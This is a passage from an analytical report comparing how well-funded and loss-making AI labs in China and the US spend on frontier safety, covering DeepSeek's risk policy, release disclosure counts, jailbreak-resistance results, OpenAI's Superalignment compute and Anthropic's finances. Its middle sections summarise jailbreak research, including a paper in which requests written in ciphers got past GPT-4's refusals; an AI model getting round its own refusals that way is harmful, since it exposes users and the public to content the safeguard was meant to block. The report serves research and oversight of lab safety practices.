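On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In it, DeepSeek acknowledges growing evidence that the most advanced models may already be able to cause large-scale harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy places each new model in a tier for each of the four risks.

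| Tier | Model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyze how close the model is to a red line, reduce the risks, consider a staged release and get approval from an ethics committee |
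| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Also show a documented safety margin below the red line |

DeepSeek promises to test every model without its guardrails before publishing the weights. Future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek keeps that promise, it will stop releasing models without any safety information. But the policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin.

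The policy will barely constrain DeepSeek while its models remain behind. Based on Concordia AI's findings, the August version of V4-Pro would be in L1 for every risk, so DeepSeek could publish its weights without asking the committee. The tiers also depend on what competitors release. If Moonshot releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek can publish a more dangerous one too and stay in L1. This is partly reasonable, because a model that is weaker than one already available adds less risk. But if every lab followed the same rule, a single careless release would loosen the limits for all of them.

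It is not known whether DeepSeek has hired more safety staff. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including security, legal affairs, policy and model development, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). They may all be existing employees with an extra duty. DeepSeek also says its safety evaluation teams are independent of its release management teams, so it must have people assigned to evaluation. Press accounts of the policy don't give their number or budget.

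The order of events fits the fourth premise of the scarcity argument, that a lab with more resources does more safety work. DeepSeek published little while High-Flyer funded it, then hired an outside tester and adopted a policy after raising billions. The new money may have made Liang more willing to take these two steps, but DeepSeek could have afforded them much earlier. Together they cost roughly $1.3 million, and High-Flyer had spent $180 million on data centers before DeepSeek existed.

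Other things also changed in 2026. A company preparing to sell shares has to reassure investors and regulators, and a published risk policy helps. DeepSeek's models had become more capable. Zhipu had already delayed releasing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities, and 刘 notes that OpenAI had described pausing some of its own training for safety reasons two weeks before DeepSeek's announcement. Any of these could have persuaded DeepSeek to act even without extra money.

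Alignment or interpretability research on DeepSeek's largest models would be better evidence that scarcity had held back its safety work, because it previously had too few chips to do such research easily. It now has more chips, and the money to buy others if it can find them. If it puts them all into a bigger model, as Liang's remarks to investors suggest it will, then money and chips were not the main reason for its thin record on safety.

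## Cash-rich tech giants compared with loss-making start-ups

DeepSeek is a single company, and its founder's priorities may explain its record. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu allow a broader comparison. They face the same laws as the start-ups and sell in the same home market, but they have far more money. If a lack of money were limiting frontier-safety work in China, the giants should be doing more of it than the start-ups.

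### The giants' profits and cash

In 2024, the year the price war began, Tencent made a profit of about $27 billion, and ByteDance, which is private and doesn't publish its accounts, reportedly made about $33 billion. Alibaba made about $18 billion in the year to March 2025. Baidu earned the least of the four, at $3.3 billion in 2024, but ended that year with about $19 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tencent had about $10.5 billion more in cash than it owed. A basic safety program costing $4 million a year would have taken about 0.1% of Baidu's profit.

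Alibaba reported a profit for the quarter to 30 September 2026 but spent more cash than it took in. Most of the figures below come from Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026), and the two for net profit come from 东方财富网's *阿里2027Q2财报* (2026).

| Alibaba, July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 | 40.5 |
| Operating profit | 29.1 | 4.3 |
| Net profit | 64.5 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted net profit | 19.9 | 3.0 |
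| Cash from operations | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Capital spending | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −5.1 |

Net profit was high mainly because of investment gains, so the adjusted figure better reflects how the business is doing.

Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan ($70 billion) in cash and liquid investments on 30 June, according to 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). At the September quarter's rate of outflow, that would last a little over three years. Zhipu's cash would last about seven years at its rate of loss in early 2026. But Alibaba's outflow comes from building data centers, which it could slow and still have a profitable business, whereas Zhipu would still be losing money if it stopped buying equipment.

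### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis's count comes from its October 2026 study, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result only if it could match specific published findings to that version of the model. The findings could be about harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that the company takes safety seriously.

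Of the 31 releases with a result, nine had one by launch and at least 16 got one only afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. China Economic Review adds that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with safety information too vague to count.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are rarer still. Only three of the nine launch documents covered tests of hacking or biological abilities, which is 0.35% of all releases. Labs published results for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, hardly more often than for other models, and 93% of reasoning models had none. Such tests matter most for these models because they include many of the labs' most capable ones.

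The table groups SemiAnalysis's figures into giants and start-ups. The last column is the number of results divided by the years each company existed between January 2021 and mid-September 2026.

| Companies | Releases | Releases with a safety result | Share of releases | Results per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four giants | 540 | 11 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| Alibaba alone | 238 | 7 | 2.9% | 1.2 |
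| Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu | 302 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% | 1.0 |

The start-ups published results for about three times as large a share of their releases as the giants did. Alibaba's release of Qwen in so many sizes and versions doesn't explain the difference, because the giants' share falls from 2.0% to 1.3% when Alibaba is excluded.

Variants still make the percentages hard to compare. If a lab releases a model in eight sizes, each in two versions, and tests only one version of the largest, it has results for one of 16 releases, or 6%. A lab that releases and tests a single flagship gets 100% for the same amount of testing. SemiAnalysis counted an average of 238 releases for Alibaba, about 100 for each of the other giants and about 63 for each start-up, so the percentages favor the start-ups.

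The last column avoids most of this problem and shows a different pattern. Alibaba has published safety results about as often as the average start-up, while the other three giants have averaged about one result per company every four years. ByteDance and Tencent both made larger profits than Alibaba in 2024, but each has published at most four results, compared with Alibaba's seven. Among the giants, then, larger profits don't go with more published results.

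The start-ups differ from each other too. Zhipu has published a safety result every year since 2022, so it accounts for at least five of the 20 results. With so few companies, one lab can shift the average for its group.

To match the start-ups' 6.3%, the giants would have needed about 34 results instead of 11. Compute for standard dangerous-capability evaluations costs up to $340,000 a set, so 23 more sets would have cost at most $7.8 million. Alibaba spends that much on capital investment in less than two and a half hours. Staff would have added to the cost, but many of the tests that SemiAnalysis accepted are much simpler than dangerous-capability evaluations.

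### Work the giants may do in private

The count measures only publications, and a giant could employ a large safety team that publishes nothing. It might have good reason not to publish, because an embarrassing result for Hunyuan could damage trust in WeChat, while StepFun has no older business to protect.

Safety work that a lab keeps private should still affect how its models behave, and outsiders can test that behavior. Holistic AI, which sells AI testing, tried jailbreaks on several models from 2025, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports how often each one resisted.

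| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

One of Alibaba's two models came last in a vendor's test of refusals, while the model from MiniMax, which has far less money, matched Claude. This suggests that Alibaba did not do much private work on refusals, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single vendor's test and Alibaba's models were relatively small. The test also covers only refusals, so it couldn't detect private research on interpretability or private tests of what a model can do.

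The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also considers companies' policies and governance, gives a similar impression. In December 2025 it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-minus.

### Guard models, testing tools and papers

The giants also publish safety work that SemiAnalysis didn't count because it isn't a test result for a particular release. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, and label the text safe, controversial or unsafe. One version checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so a service can stop a dangerous answer halfway through. Alibaba published the weights, so a start-up that can't afford to build its own filter can use Alibaba's.

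Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, other crimes and politically sensitive topics, so it does content security as well as some work that could count as frontier safety. Alibaba also has an AI governance lab, AAIG, which in 2025 published Oyster-I, a model trained to guide vulnerable users towards help instead of just refusing to answer.

Tencent's Zhuque Lab offers AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It scans AI software for known flaws and tries jailbreaks on models. Researchers at Tencent AI Lab co-wrote *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), which found that people could get past GPT-4's refusals by writing their requests in a cipher. On some subjects, certain ciphers worked almost every time. GPT-4 had learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language, but this training didn't carry over to encoded text that it could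 understand.

ByteDance researchers wrote *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), a survey that lists 29 aspects of trustworthiness and tests several models on eight of them. ByteDance's new safety department may produce more such research. Baidu sells its cloud customers chatbot filters, mostly for content security.

The giants therefore probably employ more safety staff than the start-ups, at least under a broad definition of safety. A company with tens of thousands of engineers could easily have more safety researchers than Zhipu but a smaller share of its staff working on safety. The scarcity explanation is about the amount of safety work, so a larger team at a giant would support the explanation.

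However, very little of the giants' published work tests how their own best models could be misused. The cipher paper, for example, studied OpenAI's model. Tencent already has a tool that tries jailbreaks, so it could run the tool on each Hunyuan model and publish the score for little more than the cost of writing it up. A lack of money or expertise therefore doesn't explain why Tencent so rarely publishes such results for its own models.

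### Zhipu's safety record

Zhipu has lost money in every year that it has published safety results, most of which were modest. The company reported tests for social bias and toxic language in its 2022 paper on GLM-130B. For GLM-4 in 2024 and GLM-4.5 in 2025, it gave scores on SafetyBench, which has more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on topics such as offensive language, health and illegal activities. The model has to pick the safe answer, which tests whether it knows the rules but not how it would respond to a determined attacker.

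A single server could run SafetyBench in under an hour, so Zhipu's record before 2026 is poor evidence that a loss-making lab can afford demanding safety research. It is better evidence that some safety tests cost little to run, and that the giants could have published results for many more models.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also records that Zhipu has worked with the state research institute CAICT on outside safety testing. CAICT has evaluated more models from Alibaba than from Zhipu, so this work doesn't set Zhipu apart from the giants.

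Zhipu took a bigger step when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. SemiAnalysis judged that Zhipu's documentation for the model came closer than any other Chinese lab's to a real test of dangerous abilities. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhipu and its partners also found more than 1,000 flaws in other organizations' software that they rated as medium or high risk.

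A high hacking score is a sign that a model could be misused, but Zhipu can also use it to advertise its security products. Zhipu therefore had a commercial reason to measure this danger that it wouldn't have for biological weapons or loss of control.

Zhipu screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors what the model does and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said Zhipu was, as far as they knew, the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen's weights for three years by then, and it had about 15 times as much cash as Zhipu even after Zhipu's share sale in July.

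Zhipu's origins may explain part of its record. The company grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, and its early models appeared in academic papers. The GLM-130B paper went to a major machine-learning conference, whose reviewers expect some discussion of a model's harms. Researchers at Tsinghua also created SafetyBench. A company with this background might publish safety scores out of academic habit, regardless of its finances.

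### Tight budgets inside rich companies

A giant's profits don't necessarily reach the people who build its models. Alibaba now reports its model labs, the Qwen consumer business and its Qwen office software as one segment. According to Securities Times' *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉* (2026), the segment's revenue grew by 51% in a year to 4.44 billion yuan ($660 million) in the September quarter, or 1.6% of Alibaba's total.

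Alibaba's other results give a rough idea of what this segment costs. The company uses adjusted EBITA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and some other items.

- The e-commerce business made 38.9 billion yuan.
- The cloud and computing business made 14.5% of its revenue of 61.0 billion yuan, or about 8.8 billion.
- The whole company made 32.6 billion yuan.

The first two add up to 47.7 billion yuan, 15.1 billion more than the whole company made. The AI labs and applications, the remaining businesses and central costs must therefore account for a combined loss of about 15.1 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). The labs' share could be anywhere from small to nearly all of it, but is probably large, since they have just released Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and have little revenue to pay for such models.

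A unit that depends on shopping profits may have to justify every new researcher to head office. Its managers could feel as short of money as start-up managers do, and Lin Junyang's remarks showed that they are short of chips. The chip shortage could hold back large experiments but not standard tests, whose compute would cost at most about 0.05% of the segment's revenue for one quarter.

A tight budget inside a rich company is also a decision by its executives. If Alibaba's management gives the Qwen team billions of yuan for training and nothing for safety, the team may feel short of money, but the cause is management's priorities, which more profit from online shopping wouldn't change.

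A tech giant's AI unit can also get help from other teams in the company. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a well-known security research team, was among the outside testers of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Tencent's own Hunyuan developers should be able to get the same help more easily than Zhipu did, provided they ask and the lab has time.

### Worsening cash flow

The giants have less spare cash than they used to, and their combined free cash flow turned negative in 2026. Alibaba already had a free cash outflow of 18.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025, and this grew to 44.7 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

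Cash flow is a poor explanation for the giants' publication record. SemiAnalysis's count begins in 2021, and the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was still strongly positive in 2025, so they could have published many more results before money became tighter.

Alibaba's free cash flow is negative by choice. Its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in the September quarter, but it spent more than three times that on equipment. Its chief financial officer, Xu Hong, said in November that the company would invest carefully and try to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible. If Xu has to make cuts, reducing data center spending would save far more than cutting a safety team. But buying fewer new chips would leave the Qwen team with less computing power for large safety experiments.

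ByteDance, by contrast, announced a new safety department in October 2026, after greatly increasing its AI spending that year. The timing suggests that falling cash flow was not squeezing its safety work.

### Publishing for foreign customers

Start-ups may publish safety results because they need to win trust abroad. A bank in Singapore already knows Alibaba as a large company with offices and lawyers, but it may know nothing about Zhipu except what Zhipu publishes. Zhipu made a similar argument to its shareholders. If this is right, a start-up gains more sales from safety results than a giant does, so it publishes more of them despite having less money.

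The international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 fit this explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as an industry-led effort, arranged by the British and South Korean governments, to agree on good practice. Zhipu signed them, but none of the four giants did. Signing cost nothing, so money can't explain the difference, but a little-known company had more to gain from being listed with Google and OpenAI. Zhipu didn't carry out its promises by the deadline, which suggests that it cared about being on the list at least as much as about the safety work.

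Alibaba may also have a better record because it wants foreign programmers to use Qwen and foreign companies to rent its cloud, while Baidu's Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao mainly serve people in China. Alibaba has seven results, compared with four for Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent combined. These numbers are too small to prove much, and Tencent also releases open models that foreigners can use.

MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, yet its half-year report to shareholders doesn't discuss safety. Its customers are mostly individuals using chat and video apps, who are less likely than a bank to ask for safety test results. A lab's attention to safety may therefore depend on whether its customers demand evidence of it, rather than on whether they are foreign.

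If customers' demands explain the start-ups' lead, the giants publish little because safety results are worth little to them. In the model of how a lab divides its chips, they are rich labs for which even the first block of safety work isn't worth the chips it would use. Extra money would then do little to improve Tencent's or Baidu's record of publishing safety results, but that record might improve a good deal if a large customer refused to buy a model without dangerous-capability results.

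## Whether well-funded Western labs spend a larger share on safety

A larger lab can do far more safety work than a smaller one without giving it a higher priority. Suppose two labs each assign 3% of their staff to frontier safety. The lab with 5,000 employees has 150 safety staff, and the lab with 300 has nine. If every three safety staff write one paper a year, the larger lab publishes 50 papers a year and the smaller one publishes three.

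The gap in research can be wider still. If each lab needs five people to test its models and two to maintain a safety framework, the smaller lab has two people left for research and the larger one has 143. The larger lab, with about 17 times as many safety staff, then has about 70 times as many safety researchers.

Size could therefore explain why Chinese start-ups publish little alignment or interpretability research, but not why test results are missing, because nine people are enough to run standard tests.

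If US labs turned out to spend a larger share on safety than Chinese labs, the reason could be that they value it more, or that labs start spending on safety only once they are rich. Comparing rich labs with each other helps separate these explanations, because wealth can't explain differences between labs that are all rich.

### Counts of safety staff

The best-known figure for safety staffing at the leading labs comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and she called it a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

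The labs behind this average differ widely. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Mentat also notes that the counting method is undisclosed and "safety" is undefined. The count could include people who handle spam and abuse as well as those who study loss of control, so the frontier-safety share may be well below 3.4%.

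A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. These figures are also estimates, based partly on the labs' research agendas and publications, and may be too low. At a lab with 4,000 employees, 200 safety staff would be 5% of the total and 15 would be 0.4%. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff between the two counts, but the different definitions probably explain more of the 13-fold gap.

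The share also depends on which employees are in the total. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March 2026, compared with 12% and 7% for research. Open positions don't show who already works at a company, but hiring in these proportions can lower a lab's safety share without any cut to safety. If a lab has 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees and then hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share drops from 5% to 3.3%.

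The share of a lab's researchers who work on safety can be very different from the share of all its staff who do. If 12% of a lab's employees were researchers and 3.4% were safety researchers, more than a quarter of its researchers would work on safety. A start-up with few salespeople would have a larger share of all its staff on safety than a large US lab, even if both assigned the same fraction of their researchers to it.

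### Shares of published research

Publications are easier to count than staff. An informal analysis of three labs' websites covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023, all up to 2025. A Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A statistical model estimated how the share of each company's publications about safety had changed over time.

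The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The differences between the companies were uncertain because the ranges of plausible values overlapped or nearly did.

Critics of the analysis noted that it left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. More fundamentally, critics objected that the labs rarely publish research that would help competitors build stronger models. The total therefore leaves out most capability work, and safety makes up a larger share of publications than of research.

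This bias would make a comparison with Chinese labs misleading. Suppose a US lab and a Chinese lab each complete 90 capability projects and ten safety projects in a year, so the real safety share is 10% at both. Both publish all their safety work. The US lab publishes ten of its capability projects, so half of its papers are about safety. The Chinese lab, which releases its models openly and describes how it built them, publishes 60, so only 14% of its papers are about safety.

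The absolute number of safety papers avoids this problem, but it depends on the size of the lab.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI made the most specific public promise about the share of its resources that would go to safety. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

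Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts rely heavily on insiders, some of whom may have left unhappy, but they agree that the team received far less than 20%.

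OpenAI's promise was generous but vague. One person told Fortune that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, Quartz reported. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had already secured, so it would have shrunk as a share of the total as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its stock grew fourfold a year, giving the team the full 20 units would have taken 5% of the total in 2024 and 1.25% in 2025.

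Even a small share of a large compute stock is useful. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so 1% to 2% was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 chips. With that many, a team could train five versions of a model, each needing 512 chips for a week, in one to three weeks. The same share of Zhipu's estimated research compute in 2026 would be only 240 to 480 chips, and the experiment would take five to eleven weeks.

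The episode counts against the fourth premise of the scarcity argument, that a lab with more resources does more safety work. OpenAI had far more chips than any Chinese start-up, but its safety team reportedly still lost out when competing for them. Its leaders probably felt short of chips too, because they compared what they had with what the next model needed. More chips don't end this shortage if a lab's ambitions grow as fast as its supply.

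OpenAI continued its safety work despite staff departures. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had left by August 2024. But by 2026 the company listed several safety teams, including ones for dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability. The share of its compute that goes to this work is unknown.

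The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has also promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. It committed to invest at least $1 billion of this in the 12 months from March 2026. If a tenth of that $1 billion went to frontier-safety research, the $100 million would equal about a sixth of what Zhipu or MiniMax spends on all research in a year. But the Foundation hasn't promised a specific share to that research, and its grants aren't part of OpenAI's own budget.

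### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, a lab known for safety research, disclosed detailed finances when it listed on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors.

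Those rules don't set a minimum budget for safety. The figures commentators have highlighted are for cash, revenue and computing. The ten main points in Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), don't include a safety budget. Mowshowitz does conclude that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors.

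Anthropic could clearly afford a great deal of safety work. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that the company held $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments on 30 June. This money earned $1.1 billion in interest over six months, more than the company's operating loss. A basic safety program at Chinese prices would cost about $4 million a year, which is around 16 hours of that interest.

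CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. One percent of that is $163 million, equal to 55% of MiniMax's research budget for the same period. Anthropic could therefore devote a much smaller share of its money to safety than MiniMax and still spend far more on it.

Even an Anthropic executive could say, as one at Zhipu could, that the company has no money to spare. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic has promised to spend $637 billion on computing, nearly five times what it held in cash and short-term investments.

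Fried also reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, which implies a staff of at least 5,000. At Olson's average of 3.4%, about 170 of them would work on safety. Anthropic's real share may be higher because it was founded to do safety research, or lower because it has been hiring many salespeople.

### Funding and grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of safety practices. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses evidence available up to 3 June. The institute collected public documents, test results and press reports on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute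 averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

In the table, 4 means an A, 2 a C and 0 an F. "Risk assessment" covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. "Current harms" covers results on public safety tests, privacy, incidents and military use.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | $131 billion in cash and short-term investments |
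| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Raised $122 billion in March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Google's profits |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | Profits from social media |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | $0.67 billion in cash and investments |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | Parent company has $70 billion in cash and investments |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | Owned by SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | High-Flyer, until June 2026 |
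| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | Investors, with far less than the leading US labs |

The three labs with the highest grades in the index are all extremely well funded, which fits the scarcity argument. No lab with little money got a good grade, so money may be necessary for a strong safety program.

Grades vary widely among rich companies, however. Anthropic scored two points higher than xAI, while the five US companies averaged only about one point higher than the three Chinese ones. Meta and xAI averaged 0.99, barely more than Zhipu and Alibaba's 0.88.

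xAI is the clearest example of a lab with plenty of resources and little safety work. It had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 25 times or more what Zhipu appears to have had for research. The index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, which is consistent with the two or three people in Olson's count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX now owns xAI. SpaceX expects to receive up to $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic for computing, according to Fried, though either company can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. At that rate, one hour of payments would fund a basic safety program for a year.

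Zhipu and Alibaba provide a similar comparison within China. Their scores are almost identical, and they have the same grades for risk assessment and current harms, although Alibaba had about 100 times as much in cash and investments at the end of June. A lack of money at its parent company therefore doesn't explain Alibaba's poor grade.

The failing labs have little in common financially. xAI has a rich owner and a vast number of chips. DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money but fewer chips. Mistral, the leading European developer, can buy advanced chips freely but has raised much less money than its US rivals. In its summary, the institute calls inadequate safety a global problem, not a regional one.

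More money also didn't raise most companies' grades. The institute had graded eight of the nine in December 2025, and only Meta did better in July. Zhipu fell from D to D− despite listing its shares in the meantime, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C despite raising $122 billion. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Six months is also a short time to turn money into research.

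Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all well funded, weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached specified dangers, and some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Fear of losing a race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, would explain this better than a shortage of money.

The index is limited as evidence on spending because it grades practices and disclosures, not budgets. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or discloses little of it. The four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the four lowest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers can reveal safety work that isn't public. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences in how willing companies are to share information with a US nonprofit.

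The reviewers' views may also have affected the index's results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, an objection that would also apply to Chinese labs. But Mistral also did badly on safety tests of the models themselves, and a lab that releases open models can still test them for dangerous abilities.

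The grades are also out of date for two Chinese labs. They don't reflect Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August, or the outside assessment and risk policy that DeepSeek published in late 2026. Both companies raised billions of dollars after the institute stopped collecting evidence. If their grades rise in the next edition while those of equally rich labs don't, the index will better support the idea that a lack of money had held them back.

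### Safety work as a source of money

Safety work may also attract money, which could explain a link between funding and good safety grades. Investors funded Anthropic partly for its safety research before it had a product to sell, and large companies may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Lansing (2026) argues in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic's openness about danger is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

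If this is right, the comparison between rich and poor labs exaggerates what extra money would do for safety. Anthropic would be rich partly because it was careful, and giving the same money to a less careful lab wouldn't reproduce the result.

Nobody has measured how many customers Anthropic gained through its reputation for safety, and many probably chose its models because they write good code. xAI and Meta have raised or earned enormous sums despite poor safety records, so a company doesn't need a reputation for safety to raise money.

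Safety commitments can also be expensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. In prospectus passages quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warns that the rules it supports could slow its growth, and that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less open competitors face. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warnings don't show that these costs are large. But they suggest why a lab might keep test results private even when publishing them costs almost nothing.

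A good reputation is worth more to a lab with high sales. Suppose a safety program brings in 1% more revenue. At early 2026 revenue levels, Anthropic would gain $163 million in six months and MiniMax $1.2 million. MiniMax would keep only about $210,000 after the cost of serving the extra customers, much less than the $2 million that half a year of a basic program costs. On these assumptions, the same program would pay for itself many times over at Anthropic. Low revenue could therefore discourage safety work even at a lab with plenty of cash from investors.

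Safety spending could pay for itself at MiniMax if safety results helped it win large customers it otherwise couldn't reach. At MiniMax's gross margin, a program costing $4 million a year would need to bring in about $22 million in extra annual sales to break even. That is nearly a tenth of its annual sales at the rate of early 2026, which is possible, but a lot to expect from test results alone.

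### The Chinese labs' own shares

No public figure shows what share of their money or compute the Chinese labs spend on frontier safety. The only staffing figure comes from Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey how many technical staff worked in teams focused on safety research, and Zhipu answered that its Safety Center had "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

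Zhipu has roughly 1,000 employees, judging from its total and average pay, so ten people would be 1% of its staff. At Olson's average share for the US labs, it would have about 34. But "10+" could mean ten or 30, and the two counts may define safety differently. Zhipu described the center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and filtering requests, and listed no team for longer-term research. Its frontier-safety share could be below 1%, or higher if people elsewhere in the company do such work. Zhipu gave this answer before Tang Jie promised in July to spend heavily on safety, so it provides a baseline for checking whether the company hires more safety staff.

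DeepSeek's number of safety staff is not known, but it had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025. At the US average of 3.4%, about seven of them would have worked on safety, enough for a basic program. DeepSeek published no safety results when it launched R1 and V3.1 that year, which suggests that its share was below the US average, unless its safety staff worked mainly on content security or kept their results private.

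Research papers are weaker evidence of the share a lab spends on safety. A safety team of seven that spent all its time on tests and documents would publish no alignment research, while a larger US lab that spent the same share of its resources on safety could publish dozens of papers. So the lack of such papers from DeepSeek doesn't show that it gave safety a lower priority than OpenAI did.

A fair comparison would need each lab's number of technical safety staff, its total technical staff and the share of its research compute used for frontier safety, all defined the same way. The survey already asks for the number of technical safety staff, but most of the companies that answered it, including the richest, left that number out.

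## Safety work that Chinese law requires and labs pay for

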